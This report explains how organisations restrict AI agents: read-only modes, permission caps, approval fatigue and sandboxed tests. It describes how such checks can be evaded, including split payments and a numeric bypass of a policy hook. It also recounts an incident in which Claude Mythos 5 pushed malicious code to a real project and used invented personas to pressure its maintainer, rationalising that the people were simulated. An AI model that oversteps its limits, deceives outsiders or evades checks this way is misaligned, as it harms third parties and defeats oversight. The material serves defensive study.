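Other products restrict different tools. In its planning mode, the coding assistant Continue removes the terminal and file-editing tools but keeps web access and every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. If the retailer had connected its refund system through MCP, the supposedly read-only agent could still have issued refunds.

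Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a stricter list, under which the agent can't write files and may run only read-only commands and SELECT, SHOW and DESCRIBE database queries. But in some databases, these queries can also change data. In PostgreSQL, for example, a SELECT query can call a function that deletes rows, so a read-only replica is a useful second barrier.

Claude Code's planning mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent can still run shell commands to explore the project. By default, a second model reviews those commands where that feature is available. Otherwise, the user must approve any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands. The mode also applies to any helper agents that the main agent starts, which closes the route that Chen and colleagues found in OpenCode.

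Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits, but not if the user started the session with "bypass permissions" mode available. In that case, almost no commands need review either. Even in an ordinary session, planning is usually brief. Approving the plan switches the agent to a mode in which it can edit, and some of the approval options let it continue without asking about each change. An organisation that wants an agent to stay read-only for weeks needs a restriction that the user can't lift with one keystroke.

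### Which tools only read?

To make an agent read-only, somebody has to decide which of its tools count as reading. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, did this by hand for the 69 tools in AgentDojo:

- 44 were local reads, which look up the user's own email, calendar, files, chats, travel or bank records and have no outward effect.
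- One was an external read, a tool that fetches a web page.
- 24 were writes or outward actions, such as sending an email.

A read-only agent that looks up orders and fetches web pages can still leak data, because a page request carries information. A web address can contain almost any text, and whoever runs the website can record the addresses that visitors request. An attacker who runs a website could manipulate the agent into requesting a web address that contains a customer's home address. The attacker would then have the home address even if the page didn't exist.

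Shavit tested how much this distinction matters, using a system that writes a plan from the user's request and checks the agent's calls against it. The test replayed recorded attacks on an agent built on a 2024 model, GPT-4o. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. With every call checked, 2.0% reached a harmful step, but the system also blocked something in 31.1% of legitimate tasks. When local reads could skip the check, the attack figure stayed at 2.0% and the system blocked something in only 23.2% of legitimate tasks. When the web tool could skip it too, attack success rose to 5.8%.

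The unchanged 2.0% gives limited reassurance because Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that isn't a local read, so letting local reads through could hardly change the figure. On a measure that counts any malicious call, attack success rose from 3.3% to 11.4%, because some attacks begin with a local read, such as a search of the user's email. Shavit acknowledges that the approach would miss an attack that leaks data through reads alone. The rise to 5.8% is better evidence because it shows that one misclassified tool can nearly triple the number of successful attacks.

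The results also come from an agent that was unusually easy to manipulate. In a small live trial, an agent using a newer model, GPT-5.2, followed none of 20 injected instructions. That is encouraging, but 20 attempts with one type of attack can't rule out rarer failures.

The retailer would have to classify its tools. Looking up an order is a local read, and opening a courier's tracking page is an external read. Sending a customer a reply is an outward action, even though it changes nothing in the retailer's database. Some tools do more than their names suggest, such as one that opens a complaint and also marks it as dealt with. The retailer would also have to consider which permitted tools are dangerous together, since an agent that can read customer records and open web pages has a way to send those records out.

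### The side effects of reading

Reading can cost money even when it changes nothing. A live Replit database goes idle after five minutes without a query, and compute charges stop until the next one. A program that queried it every four minutes would keep those charges running all day. Replit also bills for the agent's work in planning mode, including answers to simple questions. Large searches can slow a database for customers, which is another reason to have an agent query a replica.

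Replit notes that very recent changes can take a moment to appear in a replica. The retailer's agent could therefore report that a payment hasn't arrived when it came in a few seconds earlier.

Private data can also spread through the agent's transcripts, which may include whatever it reads and may be open to more people than the original database. When a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, Anthropic has it block the agent by default from printing a working password or access key into the transcript. That rule doesn't cover customers' addresses, so the retailer would need its own rules about what the logs keep and who can open them.

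A read-only agent does harm most directly when people act on a wrong report. If the agent wrongly reports that a parcel was lost, an employee may refund a customer who already has it, and the company then loses the same money as if the agent had issued the refund. The employee has a chance to catch the error, but only if the report is easy to check.

### AURA: reading live data and writing to a copy

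*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a read-only design that staff at the Walt Disney Company built for two streaming platforms. Its agents investigate why the platforms recommend the wrong films and programmes, then suggest changes to the code. They can read, but not change, records of real viewing sessions in data lakes (large stores of data for analysis). They write code only in a cloned repository, isolated from the live system. An engineer reviews each proposed change, and a named person is responsible for each one the company adopts.

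This separates permission to read real data from permission to edit live code. The agents need the data to find real faults, but they can suggest a fix without editing the live code. The retailer could similarly let its agent study past complaints and draft a better refund policy in a copy of the policy document.

In one run on each platform, a language model judged the recommendations in almost 200,000 sessions and marked about 23,000 as bad. AURA's agents then sorted the bad sessions into types of failure and proposed causes. The two runs cost about $349 and $253, and the initial judging accounted for at least 92% of each cost.

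The results show how convincing a wrong report can be. In an early run, the agents supported their findings with 904 session identifiers that didn't exist, labelled with the names of real collections of programmes. The software now removes any identifier that isn't in the original data. This check is reliable and easy to run, but it doesn't show whether a real session supports the agent's conclusion.

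Kim and colleagues had three other language models check a sample of the initial judgements. A majority of the models agreed with 96.0% of the sample on one platform and 87.6% on the other. Kim and colleagues have not yet had people audit the diagnoses independently. So the deployment is good evidence that agents can do this work without write access to live systems, but weaker evidence that their diagnoses are right.

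The most informative test looked at one platform's most common fault, recommending the wrong genre. AURA proposed two plausible fixes, and the team tried both offline. Neither improved the recommendations for the 1,911 sessions with the fault. The diagnosis may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the fixes poor. Reading more sessions wouldn't show which is true, so somebody has to change the system and see what happens.

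### What can an auditor learn from read-only use?

Read-only use is a good test of retrieval and diagnosis. The retailer can check whether its agent found the right order, whether the records it cited exist, and whether its explanation of a late parcel was correct. Because employees use the reports, the retailer can also measure whether the reports save time and how often employees notice a wrong one, which it can't do in shadow mode.

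The disadvantage is that employees who have read the agent's report don't judge the case blind, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence. The retailer could have some employees investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the report and compare the results.

Read-only use reveals much less about how an agent would behave if it could act. The retailer's agent never has to deal with a payment that times out or a refund that goes to the wrong card. In the Replit incident, the agent deleted the database after some queries had returned nothing. A read-only agent could have reported the empty results, or misreported them, but it could not have deleted anything, so even months of accurate reports would not have shown what it would do with write access.

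An auditor can learn a little about this from the actions that the agent attempts, but only if the restriction allows attempts to be logged. If the retailer hides the refund tool, the agent can't request a refund, so the log will contain no attempts. If the agent can see the tool but an enforcement point refuses every request, the log will show how often it tried. In the 500-task test, Sidik and Rokach's system blocked 26.2% of the 447 calls that it intercepted. About 22 of the blocked calls were harmless, so a blocked call doesn't always mean that the agent attempted something harmful. The log also can't show what the agent would have done next if a request had succeeded.

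## What conditions can be placed on an agent's use, and do they hold?

Conditional use lets the retailer learn things that read-only use doesn't show, such as how the agent reacts when a payment times out, while stated limits cap the retailer's losses. The limits work only if something checks each one before an action takes effect. Software can do that reliably for some conditions, but others depend on people, who often approve nearly everything an agent asks for.

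### The kinds of condition

| Condition | Example for the retailer | Who or what checks it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An employee must approve refunds over £50 | The enforcement point holds the refund and the employee decides | The employee approves without reading |
| Cap on value or volume | At most £50 per refund and £1,000 per day | The enforcement point compares the amount and the running total with the caps | The agent splits a large refund, if only single refunds have a cap |
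| Named users | Only the complaints team may use the agent | The login system | Somebody shares a login |
| Permitted data and places | Only UK orders, and only the retailer's own payment system | The database's access rights and a network filter | A permitted tool passes the data on |
| Monitoring | Somebody reviews each day's refunds | That person, or a program that raises alerts | The money has already gone |
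| Expiry date | Permission to issue refunds ends on 31 March | The login system, which rejects expired credentials | The date appears only in a document, and the agent carries on |

Monitoring is the weakest of these conditions for actions that are hard to undo, because it usually detects harm after it has happened. Some products try to fix this by making the user watch live. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agents and described a "watch mode", in which the agent needs the user's direct supervision on sensitive sites such as a bank's. They warn that the user may be distracted or complacent.

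### Which conditions can a machine test?

Software can check the condition "no refund over £50" because the amount is part of the tool call. Before it can check "refund only reasonable complaints", somebody has to define "reasonable" by facts the software can look up, such as a courier's record of a failed delivery.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a system with six groups of machine-testable rules. They cover who is calling, which tools that role may use, the values in the request, where the request goes, how often the agent makes such requests, and on whose behalf it acts. For example, a rule can allow three calls a minute, or treat three identical calls within five minutes as a sign that the agent is stuck in a loop.

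A testable rule can still fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split one payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one.

Some conditions also depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so checking that request alone doesn't reveal the violation. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and blocking the actions it flagged cut one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

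Organisations can also have a language model interpret a condition written in ordinary words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that reads a tool's name and description and decides whether the tool deletes, sends, spends and so on, so that a user can write a rule such as "never delete". On a deliberately difficult set of tools, the model missed 14% of the tools that such rules should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A condition that depends on this kind of interpretation is therefore less certain to hold than a cap on an amount, even though software enforces both.

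### One refund request

Suppose the retailer's agent may refund up to £50 alone and up to £500 with an employee's approval, but never more. A customer complains about a damaged chair, and the agent requests a refund of £180. In a system like the one in *No Decision Without a Record*, the request would go through these steps:

1. The enforcement point holds the request and sends its details to a decision service.
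2. The service looks up running counts, such as how many refunds the agent has requested in the last minute.
3. Two separate programs compare the request with every rule. If they disagree, the service gives no decision.
4. The service checks whether an operator has switched the agent off, whether somebody has already approved this refund, and whether the budget covers it.
5. The service saves a record of its decision, and only then replies.
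6. The enforcement point acts on the reply.

A £30 refund would get the reply "allow" and the money would move, while a £900 refund would get "deny". A £180 refund gets "ask", so it waits for an employee. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying the approval to the exact action the employee reviewed, and checking again if any detail changes. Otherwise, the agent could send £480 after an employee approved £180.

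An agent that is denied an action may try to get the same result another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that gives the agent the reason for each denial and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

### When the check gives no answer

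If the decision service crashes or the network goes down, the system can either refuse the agent's requests, which is called failing closed, or let them proceed, which is called failing open. For the retailer, failing closed means customers wait for their refunds, while failing open means refunds go out unchecked.

Oathpost fails open by default. When no decision is available, it lets the call proceed and raises an alert. It does this even when the policy is set to "enforce", unless the operator also changes the separate setting for failures. The documentation recommends failing closed for enforced policies, but a retailer that overlooked the setting could wrongly believe its £500 limit would hold during an outage.

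The check can also be lost when the service is busy. Each of its worker processes accepts at most 64 requests at once and rejects any more, which has the same effect as an outage for the rejected sender. A system that fails open could then let refunds through unchecked. Volume caps have a similar weakness. If the store that holds the running counts is unavailable, the service treats them as zero, so a limit of three refunds a minute would have no effect. The exception is roles that both enforce the policy and fail closed.

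Shaw also found a failure that an agent could cause by itself. Shaw sent the same requests through four enforcement points: inside the agent's program, in front of its tools, on the network, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. When a request could pass through more than one of these points, their decisions matched, with one exception. If a request contained a whole number of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook never consulted the decision service. When set to fail closed, the hook refused the request but left no record of a decision. When set to fail open, it let the request proceed and only increased a counter of missing records, so a manipulated agent could have avoided the policy by including such a number.

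Missing records are hard to notice. Oathpost links its records in a hash chain, where each record contains a code calculated from the one before. Changing an old record breaks the chain, but losing the newest ones leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *No Decision Without a Record* tested a weakened version of Oathpost that returned decisions before their records were safely on disk. Database crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, and every remaining chain still passed its check. The normal version, which saves records first, lost none of the decisions it returned in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault.

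Even a complete record of decisions doesn't show what happened next. In those 70 runs, the service recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the requester's two-second deadline. An auditor who wants to know which refunds the retailer paid also needs the payment system's records. Both studies test Shaw's own product with artificial requests, so they are good evidence of how such faults arise but not of how common they are.

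### Conditions that exist only in writing

Some conditions require work that software can't check, such as improving a design or finishing a manual. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) tests how such conditions arise, using language models as reviewers that could attach conditions to the projects they approved.

Canale generated 300 fictional company projects, each with five or six reviews, such as legal and security. Three models reviewed them, using rules and facts that the test supplied. A model could approve a project, approve it with conditions, send it back, suspend it or reject it. To approve a project despite a known problem, the model needed a standing permission that covered that problem, and software checked whether it had one.

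Each model had the same 391 opportunities to approve with conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 391, GPT-5.6 Luna in 347 and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in 201. The rules also allowed the models to keep their original decisions, so a higher number isn't better or worse. The check on permissions was necessary, since across the whole test the software rejected 466 of Gemini's 864 requests for conditional approval, 40 of Luna's 394 and 14 of DeepSeek's 216.

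The software checked only that a condition's text wasn't empty, so "fix this later" would have passed. Some conditions were sensible. In one case, a project had only a draft of its operating instructions, and Gemini required somebody to approve them before launch. The software kept the problem open and recorded the condition, but the test ended before anybody had to meet it.

Canale recommends recording who owns each condition and closing it only when specified evidence arrives. For the retailer, "improve refund accuracy" is too vague because it has no owner or required evidence. A better condition would be that the head of customer service checks 200 refunds by 31 March, and that the agent loses its refund tool that day unless at least 198 were correct. A person still has to judge the refunds, but software can enforce the deadline.

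### How often do people approve what agents request?

Anthropic's article on building auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do object to some things.

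A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

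Anthropic used this result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and the retailer's employees might be more careful with their employer's money. The decline over a session is more worrying, because boredom and repetition would affect the employees too.

In an earlier test, the second model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

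Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved partly from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring can be sensible for code, which is usually easy to restore, but an interruption may come too late to stop a refund.

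Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. While 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, so practitioners may be less careful than they say.

Reading an approval request doesn't always tell the user what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

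Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the agents' code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

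### Why attention fades

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how review weakens as people trust the system too readily and approve repeated requests by reflex. Reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. An employee who has approved 300 correct refunds also has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that the requests all seemed similar: "So after that, I stopped caring".

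*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for signs of this by tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people disagree with the agent less as its work gets harder. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks. The retailer could measure attention more directly by copying Anthropic's experiment, occasionally inserting a fake bad refund and counting how many employees refuse it.

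### Do fewer requests keep people's attention?

The usual response to complacency is to ask less often and more selectively. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for focusing attention on consequential, hard-to-reverse changes, highly uncertain cases, and actions that affect people other than the user.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with a reviewer who tires. The probability r that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and C, the number that the reviewer can handle before tiring:

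r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when they came up.

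An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when the system asked about 88% of routine actions. When it asked about only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. In the model, a fresh reviewer never misses anything, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and asking reviewers less often can't fix that.

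Yan's experiment with 113 people suggests that reducing the number of approval requests is not enough on its own. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions it was asked about.

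That comparison makes the rules look slightly worse than they were, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that people would probably have refused. Counting those blocks, 60.4% of the out-of-scope actions still went ahead. The participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still made most of the important decisions one at a time. All the participants supervised the same actions, but the groups' permission systems differed in several ways. The experiment therefore doesn't show why people who received fewer requests were more permissive.

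The content of approval requests may matter more than their number. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt also stated the combined consequence of the agent's steps, such as that a file built from private data was about to leave the company, they approved 24.2%. The improvement over the ordinary prompt is large, but the difference between the last two prompts is small enough to be due to chance.

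The better prompts also took longer. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the combined consequence and 16.3 with the ordinary prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The extra time matters less if an organisation rarely asks for approval, which is a better argument for fewer requests than fatigue alone. The volunteers were probably more alert than real reviewers would be, since half of what they saw was unsafe.

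Well-timed checks can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on long tasks. When the software asked for confirmation at points chosen to minimise the expected time, people finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The study measured how efficiently people corrected ordinary mistakes, not whether they would stop a dangerous action.

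The retailer could let small refunds through under a daily cap and ask an employee only about large refunds and account deletions. Each request to the employee should show the customer's earlier refunds and what can't be undone. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who divides work similarly, using auto mode for code but reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

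### How AI laboratories restrict their own models

AI laboratories also place conditions on use. Releasing a model only to vetted users is a named-user condition that applies to the whole model. The laboratory can check who the users are and what they plan to do, but it has to monitor them to find out what they actually do. A stricter condition is to allow only internal use.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is right, because the restriction prevents misuse by outsiders but doesn't limit what the model can do on the company's own systems, where it may have access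 to valuable code and computers. Internal use therefore needs its own enforcement points and monitoring. In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

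## What can be learned from an agent confined to a synthetic environment?

In a synthetic environment, the retailer can let its agent delete invented accounts and see what happens. It can also test the agent on rare events and deliberate attacks, repeating each one hundreds of times. This state can fail if the environment has a route to the outside world, or if the agent behaves differently in it than it would in live use.

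### How to build one

The retailer would have five jobs to do:

1. Invent customers, orders and complaints, including awkward ones such as duplicate accounts and fraudulent refund claims.
2. Imitate the agent's tools. The refund tool keeps its name and its usual replies, but the program behind it only changes a number in a test database.
3. Remove every live password and access key, including any in configuration files that the agent can read.
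4. Block the network, so that no request can reach the real payment provider or the internet.
5. Save a copy of the starting state and restore it before each run. Otherwise, an account that the agent deleted in one run would be missing from the next.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains why the fourth job needs particular care. An agent that fails at a task can plan again, try another tool or write new code. In effect, it searches for any method that works, and that method may take it outside the environment.

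Lu therefore recommends two boundaries. The agent, its tools and its data go inside an inner sandbox, and a separately enforced outer boundary protects real systems even if the sandbox fails. The monitoring and logs sit between the two, where the agent can't alter them. Evaluators can also put an imitation of an outside system there to see what the agent does if it gets out of the sandbox. An independent program examines the network traffic to confirm that a test connection was actually blocked. Lu reports no trial of this proposed design.

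### Sandboxes, simulations and synthetic data

People often use these terms interchangeably, but an organisation can have any one without the other two. A sandbox contains an agent, a simulation imitates how a system behaves, and synthetic data are invented records. (A "regulatory sandbox" is something else, a legal arrangement for supervised trials.)

If the retailer copies its real customer database onto a sealed computer, it has a sandbox but no simulation or synthetic data. The agent can't email anyone, but real addresses will end up in its transcripts. An imitation payment service that works from real orders, on a computer with an internet connection, is a simulation without a sandbox or synthetic data. If an employee adds an invented customer to the live shop, the data are synthetic, but the agent's refunds and emails are real.

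When a supplier says it tested an agent "in a sandbox", the retailer should ask what the agent could reach, which systems were imitations and where the records came from.

### Did the agent fail, or did the test?

Suppose a customer changes their address after the agent has looked it up, and the agent sends a replacement lamp to the old address. The agent may have been careless, but the test software may also have changed the address before the agent looked, failed to show the agent the new one, or marked the old address as correct.

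Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a system to rule out such explanations. Before any agent runs, the system checks five things:

- The change happens once, at the right moment, and alters nothing else.
- What the agent will see matches the underlying records.
- A scripted program can complete the task, so the task is possible.
- A deliberately careless scripted program fails, so the test can detect carelessness.
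- The grading software rejects known errors and accepts correct work.

An inconclusive check doesn't count as a pass. After each run, the system checks whether the run was valid before checking whether the agent succeeded. Separate code then recomputes the verdict from the saved evidence.

In one test, an agent had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, and in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to check and a link to the source. When the page displayed the new location, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In a similar test with insurance claims, the same model checked again without help and succeeded in all 10 tasks. The samples are small and come from one artificial workplace, but the clinic result suggests a simple fix for the retailer, which could show the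 current address on the page where the agent confirms a delivery.

Kadu and colleagues also tested their grading on deliberately corrupted records. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean. In another set, which came from outside the project, it caught 25 of 39, while simple checks of the logs caught 4. Because the grading still missed 14 corrupted records, the retailer should have a person read the transcripts behind any result that matters.

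### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned what can happen when containment is incomplete. It was running seven models on a cyber security challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

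According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

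The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm. But UK AISI acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

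The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent broke out. But nothing equivalent protected people on the internet, and the monitoring wasn't designed to follow the test in real time. The agents' open internet connection also made the reset between runs incomplete, because restoring a sandbox to its starting state can't remove what an agent has left elsewhere. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and later agents found and used them.

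The institute also attributes this behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. It adds that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

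Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that UK AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access by default. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

A synthetic environment can also be connected to the internet without anybody knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth later in transcripts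 that the search had missed. These cases are a good argument for Lu's independent check, since everyone involved believed that the network was closed and nobody had confirmed it.

### Did Mythos 5 think the maintainer was fictional?

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this for the institute by replaying the incident in a synthetic environment, where another model made up the replies to every tool call.

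On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

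The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. For example, it often cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

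The synthetic environment let the institute replay the episode 225 times for each model and change how much the agent knew, which it could never have done with the real maintainer. The 3 runs in 25 also show that an instruction is a poor substitute for a closed network. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, UK AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

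### Can agents tell that they are in a test?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models held back in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
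| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Good results need the same scrutiny that Kadu and colleagues apply to failures. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its limit on how much text it could process before the test was due to end.

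Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The institute therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

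A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct, and it could then behave worse in a test than in live use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. It might have been more careful with a real maintainer, although the attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

Models also say that nothing is real when that is false. Mythos 5 did so in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed such suspicions in 0.76% of its real internal work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model makes this claim. That seems right for Mythos 5, which reached its conclusion from poor evidence and kept to it despite good evidence against it. It is harder to say what GPT-6 Astra's 32% implies about live use.

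### Making tests more realistic

Williams and colleagues found that a model could label nearly all traditional tests as tests. One remedy is to make the tests look more like real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls.

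In the first, the testing model drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the testing model revises each one twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The second is for coding agents and runs the model under test inside software that people use for real work, such as Claude Code.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript about half the time. The first method raised the rate at which the copy picked the test transcript from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, the second method raised it from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2%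 to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

Even after the first method, Opus 4.8 picked out the real transcript 93% of the time. This probably overstates the problem, because a model comparing two transcripts side by side may notice things it would miss during a task. Still, the remaining gap is large, and larger for Opus 4.8 than for Sonnet 4.6.

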